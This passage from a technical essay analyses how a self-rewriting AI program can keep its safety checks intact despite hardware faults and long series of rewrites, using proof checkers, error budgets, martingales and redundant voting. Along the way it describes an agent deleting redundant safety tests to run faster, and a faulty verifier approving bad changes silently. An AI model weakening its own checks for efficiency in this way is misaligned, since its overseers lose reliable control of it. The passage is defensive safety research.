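A rough estimate gives about the same result. The program moves forward half a place per step on average, so it needs about 198 steps to cover 99 places, and 198 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0000198.

This method requires the program to finish with probability 1. An updater meant to run forever doesn't meet that condition, though a single proof search or rewrite might.

### A Gödel machine on error-prone hardware

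Schmidhuber considers a Gödel machine with unreliable hardware in two short paragraphs. The machine already calculates expected rewards in an uncertain environment, and he proposes extending these calculations to the hardware. An axiom that a counter always goes from n to n + 1 would become an axiom that it does so with some probability. There would then be no certain theorems, only statements that are true "with such and such probability", and the proof verifier would have to allow for this. He thinks this may be the most realistic version, since all physical hardware makes errors.

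Such a machine would have a reason to keep its own redundancy. Suppose a rewrite would save 990 seconds of computing by deleting a second test of the heater's limit. Each second is worth 1 point, and each setting above 100 costs a million. If deleting the test would lead to q more such settings on average over the machine's life, the expected gain is

990 − 1,000,000q

With axioms that describe perfect hardware, q is 0 and the machine can prove that it should delete the test. With realistic axioms, it keeps the test if q is more than 0.00099. If q is 0.0005, it deletes the test, with an expected gain of 490 points and a 1 in 2,000 chance of an unsafe setting. An engineer who wants a firm limit on that risk has to write the limit into the machine's goal.

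#### Who checks the checker?

Suppose the machine proves that a rewrite will fail with probability at most δ. The proof checker runs on the same unreliable hardware, so it may have accepted a bad proof. If that happens with probability η, the best overall guarantee is

Pr(the rewrite fails) ≤ δ + η

With δ = 10⁻¹² and η = 10⁻⁶, the theorem's bound is one in a trillion, but the actual guarantee is only about one in a million. The machine could try to prove that η is smaller, but the same checker would have to check that proof, and a defect that makes it accept bad proofs might also make it accept a bad proof of its own reliability. A second checker to verify the first would have its own η, and so on. Schmidhuber's proposal doesn't resolve this regress.

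The regress can end because the bound on η can come from outside the machine. Whether a particular checking program tolerates a particular set of faults is a mathematical question, so the answer doesn't depend on which computer checks the proof. Engineers can check the proof on many different computers before they install the program, and again whenever they have doubts. They still have to know how often the machine's parts fail and whether the fault model includes the faults that occur, which proofs can't establish. The regress therefore ends in measurements, as does the chain of hardware assumptions down to the silicon.

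This solution works best if the checker never changes. If the machine replaces its checker, as Milawa does, the new checker needs its own proof of fault tolerance. Checking that proof only on the machine would bring back the original problem at each replacement. The machine could instead send the proof to separate computers and wait for their results.

### Keeping the redundancy through rewrites

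None of these proofs covers a program that rewrites itself while faults occur. Extending them to the heater's updater requires a specification that includes faults. Otherwise an agent could delete repeated lines, such as the cautious programmer's second test, to make the code faster. The updater should require a proof that the output never exceeds 100 even if the processor skips any one instruction. The four-line routine doesn't meet this requirement, so the agent can't go back to it.

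The specification doesn't have to mention repetition. Skipping the test in the original routine was harmless, so the protected version needs that line only once:

```
1   c := 100
2   c := 100
3   if x ≤ c, go to line 6
4   x := c
5   x := c
6   return x
7   return x
```

This version is one instruction shorter and still meets the stricter specification. So the agent can keep optimising its code, including the redundancy, as long as the result tolerates the specified faults.

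If the agent can also rewrite the updater, each new updater needs a proof that, even with the allowed faults, it installs only routines that meet the fault-aware specification and only updaters that meet this same condition. Otherwise, one rewrite could keep the current routine's protection but remove the requirement that later routines have it. The proof can avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem by showing, as in Milawa, that the new updater accepts only what the original would have accepted.

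Stored code needs more attention in a self-modifying program than in an ordinary one. Perry and colleagues assume that stored code never changes, and their processor has no instruction that could write to it. Carbin and colleagues assume that the machine stores, fetches and decodes instructions reliably. Both assumptions are reasonable for a fixed program in error-correcting memory. But a self-modifying program handles its future instructions as data, so a faulty register can corrupt them before they reach that memory. In Rely's terms, everything that handles the new code between the check and the installation has to run on reliable hardware. One possible alternative is to extend Perry and colleagues' method by keeping a green and a blue copy of the candidate and comparing them before the processor stores each instruction.

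A program that runs for years will also have more than one fault. To use a theorem that allows one fault per period, the updater has to repair each fault before the next period begins. If one of three checkers has been broken for a month, the next fault counts as a second one, which the theorem doesn't cover. The specification should therefore require every new version to restore full redundancy within a fixed time, a property Burlyaev and Fradet proved for their circuits. The proof must also cover the process of replacing the code. If the updater changes three copies of a routine one at a time, the old and new versions will briefly run together. They may return different settings that are both below 100, and the updater must not treat that difference as a fault.

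Writing a fault-aware proof for each candidate could take a lot of work. LAPSE's proofs took an expert up to half an hour per routine on top of the ordinary proof, and longer for the password checker. An agent that makes thousands of rewrites would need to automate them. It would be simpler to let the agent write unprotected code and have a fixed, verified procedure add the redundancy afterwards. One theorem then covers every future candidate, just as Burlyaev and Fradet's theorems cover every circuit. The program may be slower than necessary because the agent can't optimise the protection. The procedure also has to run correctly each time, and it has to run after any optimisation that might remove repeated calculations. In an experiment of this kind, Perry and colleagues' compiler added the second copy of the calculations just before it assigned registers and scheduled the instructions.

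The updater also has to protect the fault model. In LAPSE, the maximum number of skips is a setting called max_faults, which is 1 in the main case studies. If an updater stored this number in ordinary memory and its last bit flipped, the value would become 0. The updater would then accept proofs that assume no faults, and the next optimisation could remove all the redundancy. The number should therefore be in read-only memory with the heater's limit. Engineers may still have to change it when they move the program to a new chip, because the old proofs, though still valid, cover only the faults expected on the old chip.

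## The risk of failure over a long series of rewrites

Suppose a fault-aware proof shows that each rewrite has at most a one in a billion chance of going wrong. A program that rewrites itself ten times is then very unlikely to go wrong. But if the risk is actually one in a billion, a program that rewrites itself a billion times will more likely than not go wrong at least once.

### The accumulation argument

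Yudkowsky used this arithmetic to argue for proofs, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced his paper with Herreshoff, and in related online discussions. The argument has four premises:

1. If every rewrite carries a fresh chance of corrupting the program's goals, however well the earlier rewrites went, corruption becomes almost certain over a billion rewrites.
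2. Tests on sample problems can't make that chance small enough.
3. Self-modification takes place, at least at first, inside a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment.
4. A proof is as strong as its axioms. If the axioms are true, relying on proofs adds no significant fresh chance of failure at each step.

Yudkowsky concluded that, at some stages of an AI's development, something like mathematical proof may be appropriate for rewrites that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the program's goals. He didn't promise perfect safety.

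If each of n rewrites fails independently with probability p, then

Pr(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If each rewrite fails with probability p = 10⁻⁹, then over n = 10⁹ rewrites np is 1 and the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. After ten billion rewrites it is 99.995%. If p is 10⁻¹², the probability over a billion rewrites is 0.1%. Any fixed p above zero makes failure nearly certain after enough rewrites, but the probability of failure over a given number of rewrites depends on np.

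The second premise is easy to defend for rare catastrophes. To be 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁹, an engineer needs about 3 billion tests without a failure. Jacob Steinhardt objected that statistics can sometimes give extremely high confidence from far fewer samples. He was right about averages. If scores lie between 0 and 1, about 1.2 million independent samples are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01, with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being wrong. But an estimate that accurate can still miss a catastrophe that happens once in a thousand cases. Yudkowsky replied that he would accept a tiny failure probability from any method whose assumptions were true. He doubted that they would be, because the test cases would have to come from exactly the same distribution as the situations in which the program later runs.

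The fourth premise is about how doubts combine. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a proof system's axioms are true. The risk from false axioms is 1% whether the program rewrites itself once or a billion times, because every rewrite relies on the same axioms. By contrast, a program with an independent 1% risk of failure at each rewrite has a 99% chance of failing within 459 rewrites.

### Errors of reasoning and errors of hardware

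Even without proofs, errors of reasoning may not be independent. One commenter pointed out that a design flaw is either present or absent, so a run of good rewrites is evidence that it is absent. This works for large flaws, since one that spoils half of all rewrites has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying hidden for ten of them. But a flaw that spoils one rewrite in a billion would almost certainly stay hidden, and that is the kind of flaw that matters over a very long series.

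Hardware faults accumulate differently. An axiom of arithmetic is true or false once and for all, while "this memory keeps its contents" is a claim about every moment of the machine's life, and each moment is another opportunity for it to be false. If a is the probability that the logic, the specification or the checker's design is wrong from the start, and h is the probability that a hardware fault defeats the gate during any one rewrite, then

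Pr(failure within n rewrites) ≤ a + nh

Ordinary proofs keep n from multiplying a, but they don't change nh. The condition "if the axioms are true" in Yudkowsky's fourth premise therefore covers both a, which stays the same as the series gets longer, and nh, which grows.

Whether nh is large depends on the chip. If each check takes one second, a billion checks take about 32 years. In that time, a megabyte of flip-flops at Pickard's upper rate of 50 FIT would have 0.014 bit flips on average, while a defective accelerator at Mitra and colleagues' median rate would produce about 250 wrong outputs. Most of these errors might be harmless, but one in the wrong place is enough to cause a failure. Yudkowsky's third premise therefore describes healthy chips well but not defective ones.

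Exposure time is a better measure of the risk than the number of rewrites, because random faults happen at a rate per hour. If each check took a millisecond instead of a second, a billion checks would take about 12 days, and the expected number of bit flips during them would fall by a factor of a thousand. A specification in memory is exposed to faults even while the program makes no rewrites.

Yudkowsky did consider hardware faults in his exchange with Steinhardt. He suggested starting from transistors that rarely fail and proving that the whole program still works if any one instruction goes wrong, which is a fault-aware proof. If a rewrite has 10⁻⁹ wrong instructions on average, and they occur independently, the chance of two or more is about

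(10⁻⁹)² / 2 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁹

so a billion rewrites would fail with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is excellent, though still far from the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per rewrite that the two of them were discussing. Reaching that figure would take a program that tolerates ten wrong instructions, and the faults would have to be truly independent.

### Risks that shrink

The first premise assumes that the risk doesn't fall towards zero. Another commenter observed that if the successive risks are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they add up to less than 2%, however many rewrites there are. The sum approaches 1/90, or about 1.1%.

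Other participants asked why the risks would shrink. One thought that it would take outside help or a great deal of time. Another accepted that an AI could use some of its growing computing power to make each rewrite safer than the last, but only if somebody had designed it to do so. Otherwise, it might accept a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ every time to save effort. These answers don't contradict the commenter's arithmetic, but they show that the reduction in risk has to be engineered. This is especially clear for hardware, since the series requires a risk of 10⁻²¹ by the 20th rewrite, while the processor's error rate stays the same.

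The risks don't need to fall nearly that fast. An error budget is a limit on the total probability of failure, divided among the steps of a series. To keep the total below ε, the updater can allow rewrite k a failure probability of

ε_k = 6ε / (π²k²)

because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. With a total budget of one in a million, the first rewrite gets 6.1 × 10⁻⁷, the thousandth 6.1 × 10⁻¹³ and the billionth 6.1 × 10⁻²⁵. Shares proportional to 1/k would fall too slowly, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, although it reaches only about 21 after a billion terms.

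*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies such a budget to a program that accepts changes on statistical evidence instead of proofs. Before each test, the gate reserves a probability α_k of accepting a change that is no improvement. If the reserved amounts never add up to more than δ, the chance of ever accepting such a change is at most δ. The proof only adds the probabilities, so errors in different tests don't have to be independent. The original version used the 1/k² schedule above. A simpler alternative is δ/(k(k + 1)), which works because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1.

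In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted a method for numerical integration over 2,000 simulated series of 40 rounds each. With only a quick screening test, the program accepted at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5% of the series. With the error budget, it accepted no such changes but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate, which allowed each test a 5% error rate and had no overall budget, also made no mistakes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the error budget. The experiment therefore supports careful testing more than it supports the budget itself.

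The guarantee doesn't cover hardware faults. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget in a protected layer that the program can't rewrite, and they assume this layer executes its rules correctly. On real hardware, the total risk is δ plus the chance that a fault in that layer lets a bad change through at some point in the series.

### Martingales

Steinhardt proposed a different way to bound the total risk, using a submartingale, which is a random quantity whose expected next value is never below its present value. Benja, another participant in the discussion, worked out how this could apply. Let X measure the condition of the system on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an irreversible catastrophe. If X is a submartingale, its expected value at any later time is at least its starting value. Since X can't exceed 1, the probability that it is still above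 0 is also at least that starting value. A system that starts at 0.99 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever failing.

For example, suppose X moves up or down by 0.01 at each rewrite, with equal probability, and stays put once it reaches 0 or 1. If it starts at 0.99, the probability that it ever reaches 0 is exactly 1%. The risk does not keep adding up, because one step up from 0.99 takes X to 1, where it can no longer fall.

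Benja thought this mostly restated the problem, because it doesn't say how to build a system with such an X. Steinhardt answered that restating a problem can suggest solutions. A program might accept a risky change only if it expects to learn enough from the change to reduce its later risks by at least as much.

This approach can't offset a constant hardware risk. If a fault takes X to 0 with probability h at every rewrite, X has to grow by an average factor of at least 1/(1 − h) when no fault occurs, to keep its expected value from falling. With h = 10⁻⁹ and a start at 0.99, X would reach its ceiling of 1 after about 10 million rewrites, and after that no such X can exist. The hardware would have to become more reliable as the series went on.

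Martingales do work well within a single test, and Wu and colleagues use them there. Their gate works like a gambler who starts with 1 coin and bets that the candidate is better than the current program. Suppose the gambler always stakes a quarter of the money, so it is multiplied by 1.25 when the candidate wins a comparison and by 0.75 when it loses. If the candidate is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance of ever reaching 40 coins is at most 1 in 40. The gate can therefore accept the candidate at 40 coins with an error probability of at most 0.025, which is the first share of a 5% error budget under the simpler schedule.

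Later tests require more money, with the tenth needing 2,200 coins and the billionth about 2 × 10¹⁹. But the money grows exponentially when the candidate keeps winning, so the number of consecutive wins needed rises only from 17 at the first test to 35 at the tenth and 200 at the billionth. Real improvements rarely win every time. In one simulation, the stricter standard at the tenth test cut the chance of recognising a small but real improvement from 28.7% to 4.6%.

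A participant in the 2013 discussion objected that statistical guarantees break whenever the context changes. That objection still applies, since Wu and colleagues say that a change in the distribution of test cases requires a new argument for the test's validity.

### Repairing earlier errors

Another reply to Yudkowsky was that a bug doesn't have to persist through a billion rewrites, because the tenth version of a program might find and fix a mistake that its original designers missed. If so, an early error is not a permanent failure, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives only the chance that something goes wrong at some point.

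The share of rewrites during which a program is corrupted can be far smaller than the chance that it is ever corrupted. If each rewrite corrupts a healthy program with probability 10⁻⁹, and each later rewrite repairs a corrupted one with probability 1/100, a corruption lasts about 100 rewrites on average. In the long run, the program is corrupted for about one rewrite in 10 million. But the chance of at least one corruption in a billion rewrites is still 63%, which matters if 100 rewrites are long enough to do serious damage.

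Yudkowsky's defenders in the thread answered that the bug might be in the code that decides what counts as a bug. One of them added that a series of flawed changes could plausibly end in a program that pursues some goal, but nothing would steer it towards the original one. For example, if the heater's updater has stored a wrong limit of 228, it has no chance of correcting the number unless it can compare it with a correct copy in read-only memory.

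Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured how much the old copy matters. They changed the instructions of a language-model agent that handles airline bookings and then undid the changes. When they restored a saved copy, 95% of test tasks had the same outcome as before. Two runs of the unchanged agent also matched on 95% of tasks, because the agent behaves somewhat randomly. They then hid the old instructions and had the system work out how to undo the changes itself. Its three attempts gave the original outcome on 75%, 83% and 90% of a different set of tasks, compared with 98% for an unchanged agent.

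Even a perfect undo comes too late for users whose tasks were already affected. While the changes were live, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks, beyond the 8% that varied by chance. Almost as many tasks went from failure to success as from success to failure, so the effect would have been hard to detect from the average success rate.

Wang and Qi propose letting an agent change without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and measured how well its verifier agrees with a trusted one. They have good reason to require this measurement. On their own platform, a language model that scored the diversity of training data gave 0.250 in all 40 runs at one level of variety, however unbalanced the data were, and reported no error. They recommend testing a verifier by removing the property it is supposed to judge and seeing whether its score changes.

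Their study covers bad changes that a verifier approves by mistake and leaves out hardware faults, but a damaged proof checker could also appear to work normally. The heater's engineers could adapt the test by occasionally submitting a routine that returns 228 and confirming that the checker rejects it. This would quickly expose a checker that accepts everything, but not one that no longer tests a rarely used rule.

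### How many copies a billion rewrites need

Redundancy can prevent failures, not just limit how long they last as repairs do. To meet the 1/k² budget, the updater has to become more reliable with every rewrite, which it can do by running more copies of the check.

Suppose r copies vote, each is wrong independently with probability p below one half, and the vote itself is perfect. The majority can be wrong only if at least half of the copies are. Any particular pattern with that many wrong copies has a probability of at most (p(1 − p))^(r/2), and there are at most 2ʳ patterns. Multiplying these gives

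Pr(wrong majority) ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(r/2)

To keep this within the budget for rewrite k, the number of copies has to satisfy

r ≥ 2 ln(π²k² / 6ε) / ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

The rewrite number appears only inside a logarithm, so r grows very slowly. With p and ε both equal to one in a million, the formula gives:

| Copies | Bound on a wrong majority | Enough up to rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
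| 5 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4,358 |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.2 million |
| 9 | 5.1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1.09 billion |
| 11 | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁰ | 540 billion |

Each extra pair of copies lets the series run 500 times as long. Nine copies are enough for the billionth rewrite, and the chance of a wrong verdict anywhere in the series stays below one in a million.

Engineers can use fewer copies if they know the length of the series in advance. For a billion rewrites, they can give each one an equal share of the risk budget, 10⁻¹⁵. Five copies are then enough for the whole series, since the probability of a wrong majority is about 10p³ = 10⁻¹⁷. Five are also enough for the billionth rewrite under the 1/k² budget if the updater accepts a candidate only when all five copies accept it, since a bad candidate then passes with a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

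The assumption of perfect voting matters, because a single voter that wrongly approves a candidate once in a billion times would bring back the 63% risk over a billion rewrites. The voting therefore has to become more reliable as copies are added. The updater also has to store k in a way that survives faults and restarts. If the count went back to 1, the updater would return to three copies when it needed nine. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that their budget has to include tests that failed or were interrupted.

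Extra copies work this well because a random hardware error does not depend on the candidate. Scrivens (2026) shows in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that errors of judgement are different. Scrivens asks when a gate can accept an unlimited number of safe changes while keeping the expected number of unsafe changes it accepts finite. A classifier, which judges candidates by measurable features, cannot do this if safe and unsafe candidates overlap and the risk allowed at step n falls like 1/nᵖ for some p > 1.

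Suppose a classifier gives every candidate a score, and safe candidates score one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones on average. To accept only one in a million unsafe candidates, the threshold must be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. That is still 3.75 above the safe average, so only about 87 in a million safe candidates pass. If proofs could be found for half of the safe candidates, a gate that required proofs would accept 500,000 in a million. Requiring several classifiers to agree doesn't remove the limit, because the combination is also a classifier.

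Scrivens assumes that changes are continuous, like those to a neural network's parameters, so the impossibility result may not apply directly to edits of program text. The favourable result for proofs also leaves out hardware faults, because it defines a sound verifier as having a false-acceptance rate of zero. If faults made the verifier accept an unsafe candidate with even a tiny constant probability, the expected number of unsafe acceptances would grow without limit, and the verifier would fail the same requirement as the classifier. Unlike the classifier, the verifier could meet the requirement again if more copies of it were added, and good candidates would still pass almost every time, provided that the copies failed independently.

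### Shared causes

Copies on real hardware don't fail completely independently. Let c be the probability, at each rewrite, that a common-mode fault makes enough copies wrong at once to let a bad change through. Even if the budget covers all the independent errors, the total risk is now

Pr(failure within n rewrites) ≤ ε + 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

where the shared faults in different rewrites are independent of each other. Extra copies don't reduce the part that grows with n, which is:

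| c | 1 million rewrites | 1 billion rewrites | 1 trillion rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 99.995% | Almost 100% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The first row matches the earlier example, in which only 1% of the copies' errors had a shared cause, so it is not especially pessimistic.

To keep the shared risk over a billion rewrites to one in a million, c has to be about 10⁻¹⁵ or less. Engineers couldn't establish this by testing the whole system. To be 95% confident, they would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ trials without a shared failure, which would take 95 million years at one trial per second. Yudkowsky's objection to statistical testing therefore also applies to the hardware under the proofs. To show that c is this small, engineers would have to know what the copies share and have separate evidence about how often each shared part fails.

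An error budget could in principle cover shared faults too, but c would have to keep falling throughout the series. Adding two more copies reduces the independent risk by a known factor every time. Engineers have no equivalent method for shared faults, though they can remove a shared cause when they find one.

It may be easier to reduce n, the number of rewrites. If an agent combines a thousand small improvements into one candidate with one proof, a billion improvements need only a million rewrites. If the risk from shared faults is c = 10⁻¹² per rewrite, the total risk from them falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The risk falls less if the combined proof takes much longer to check, because a fault is more likely during a longer check.
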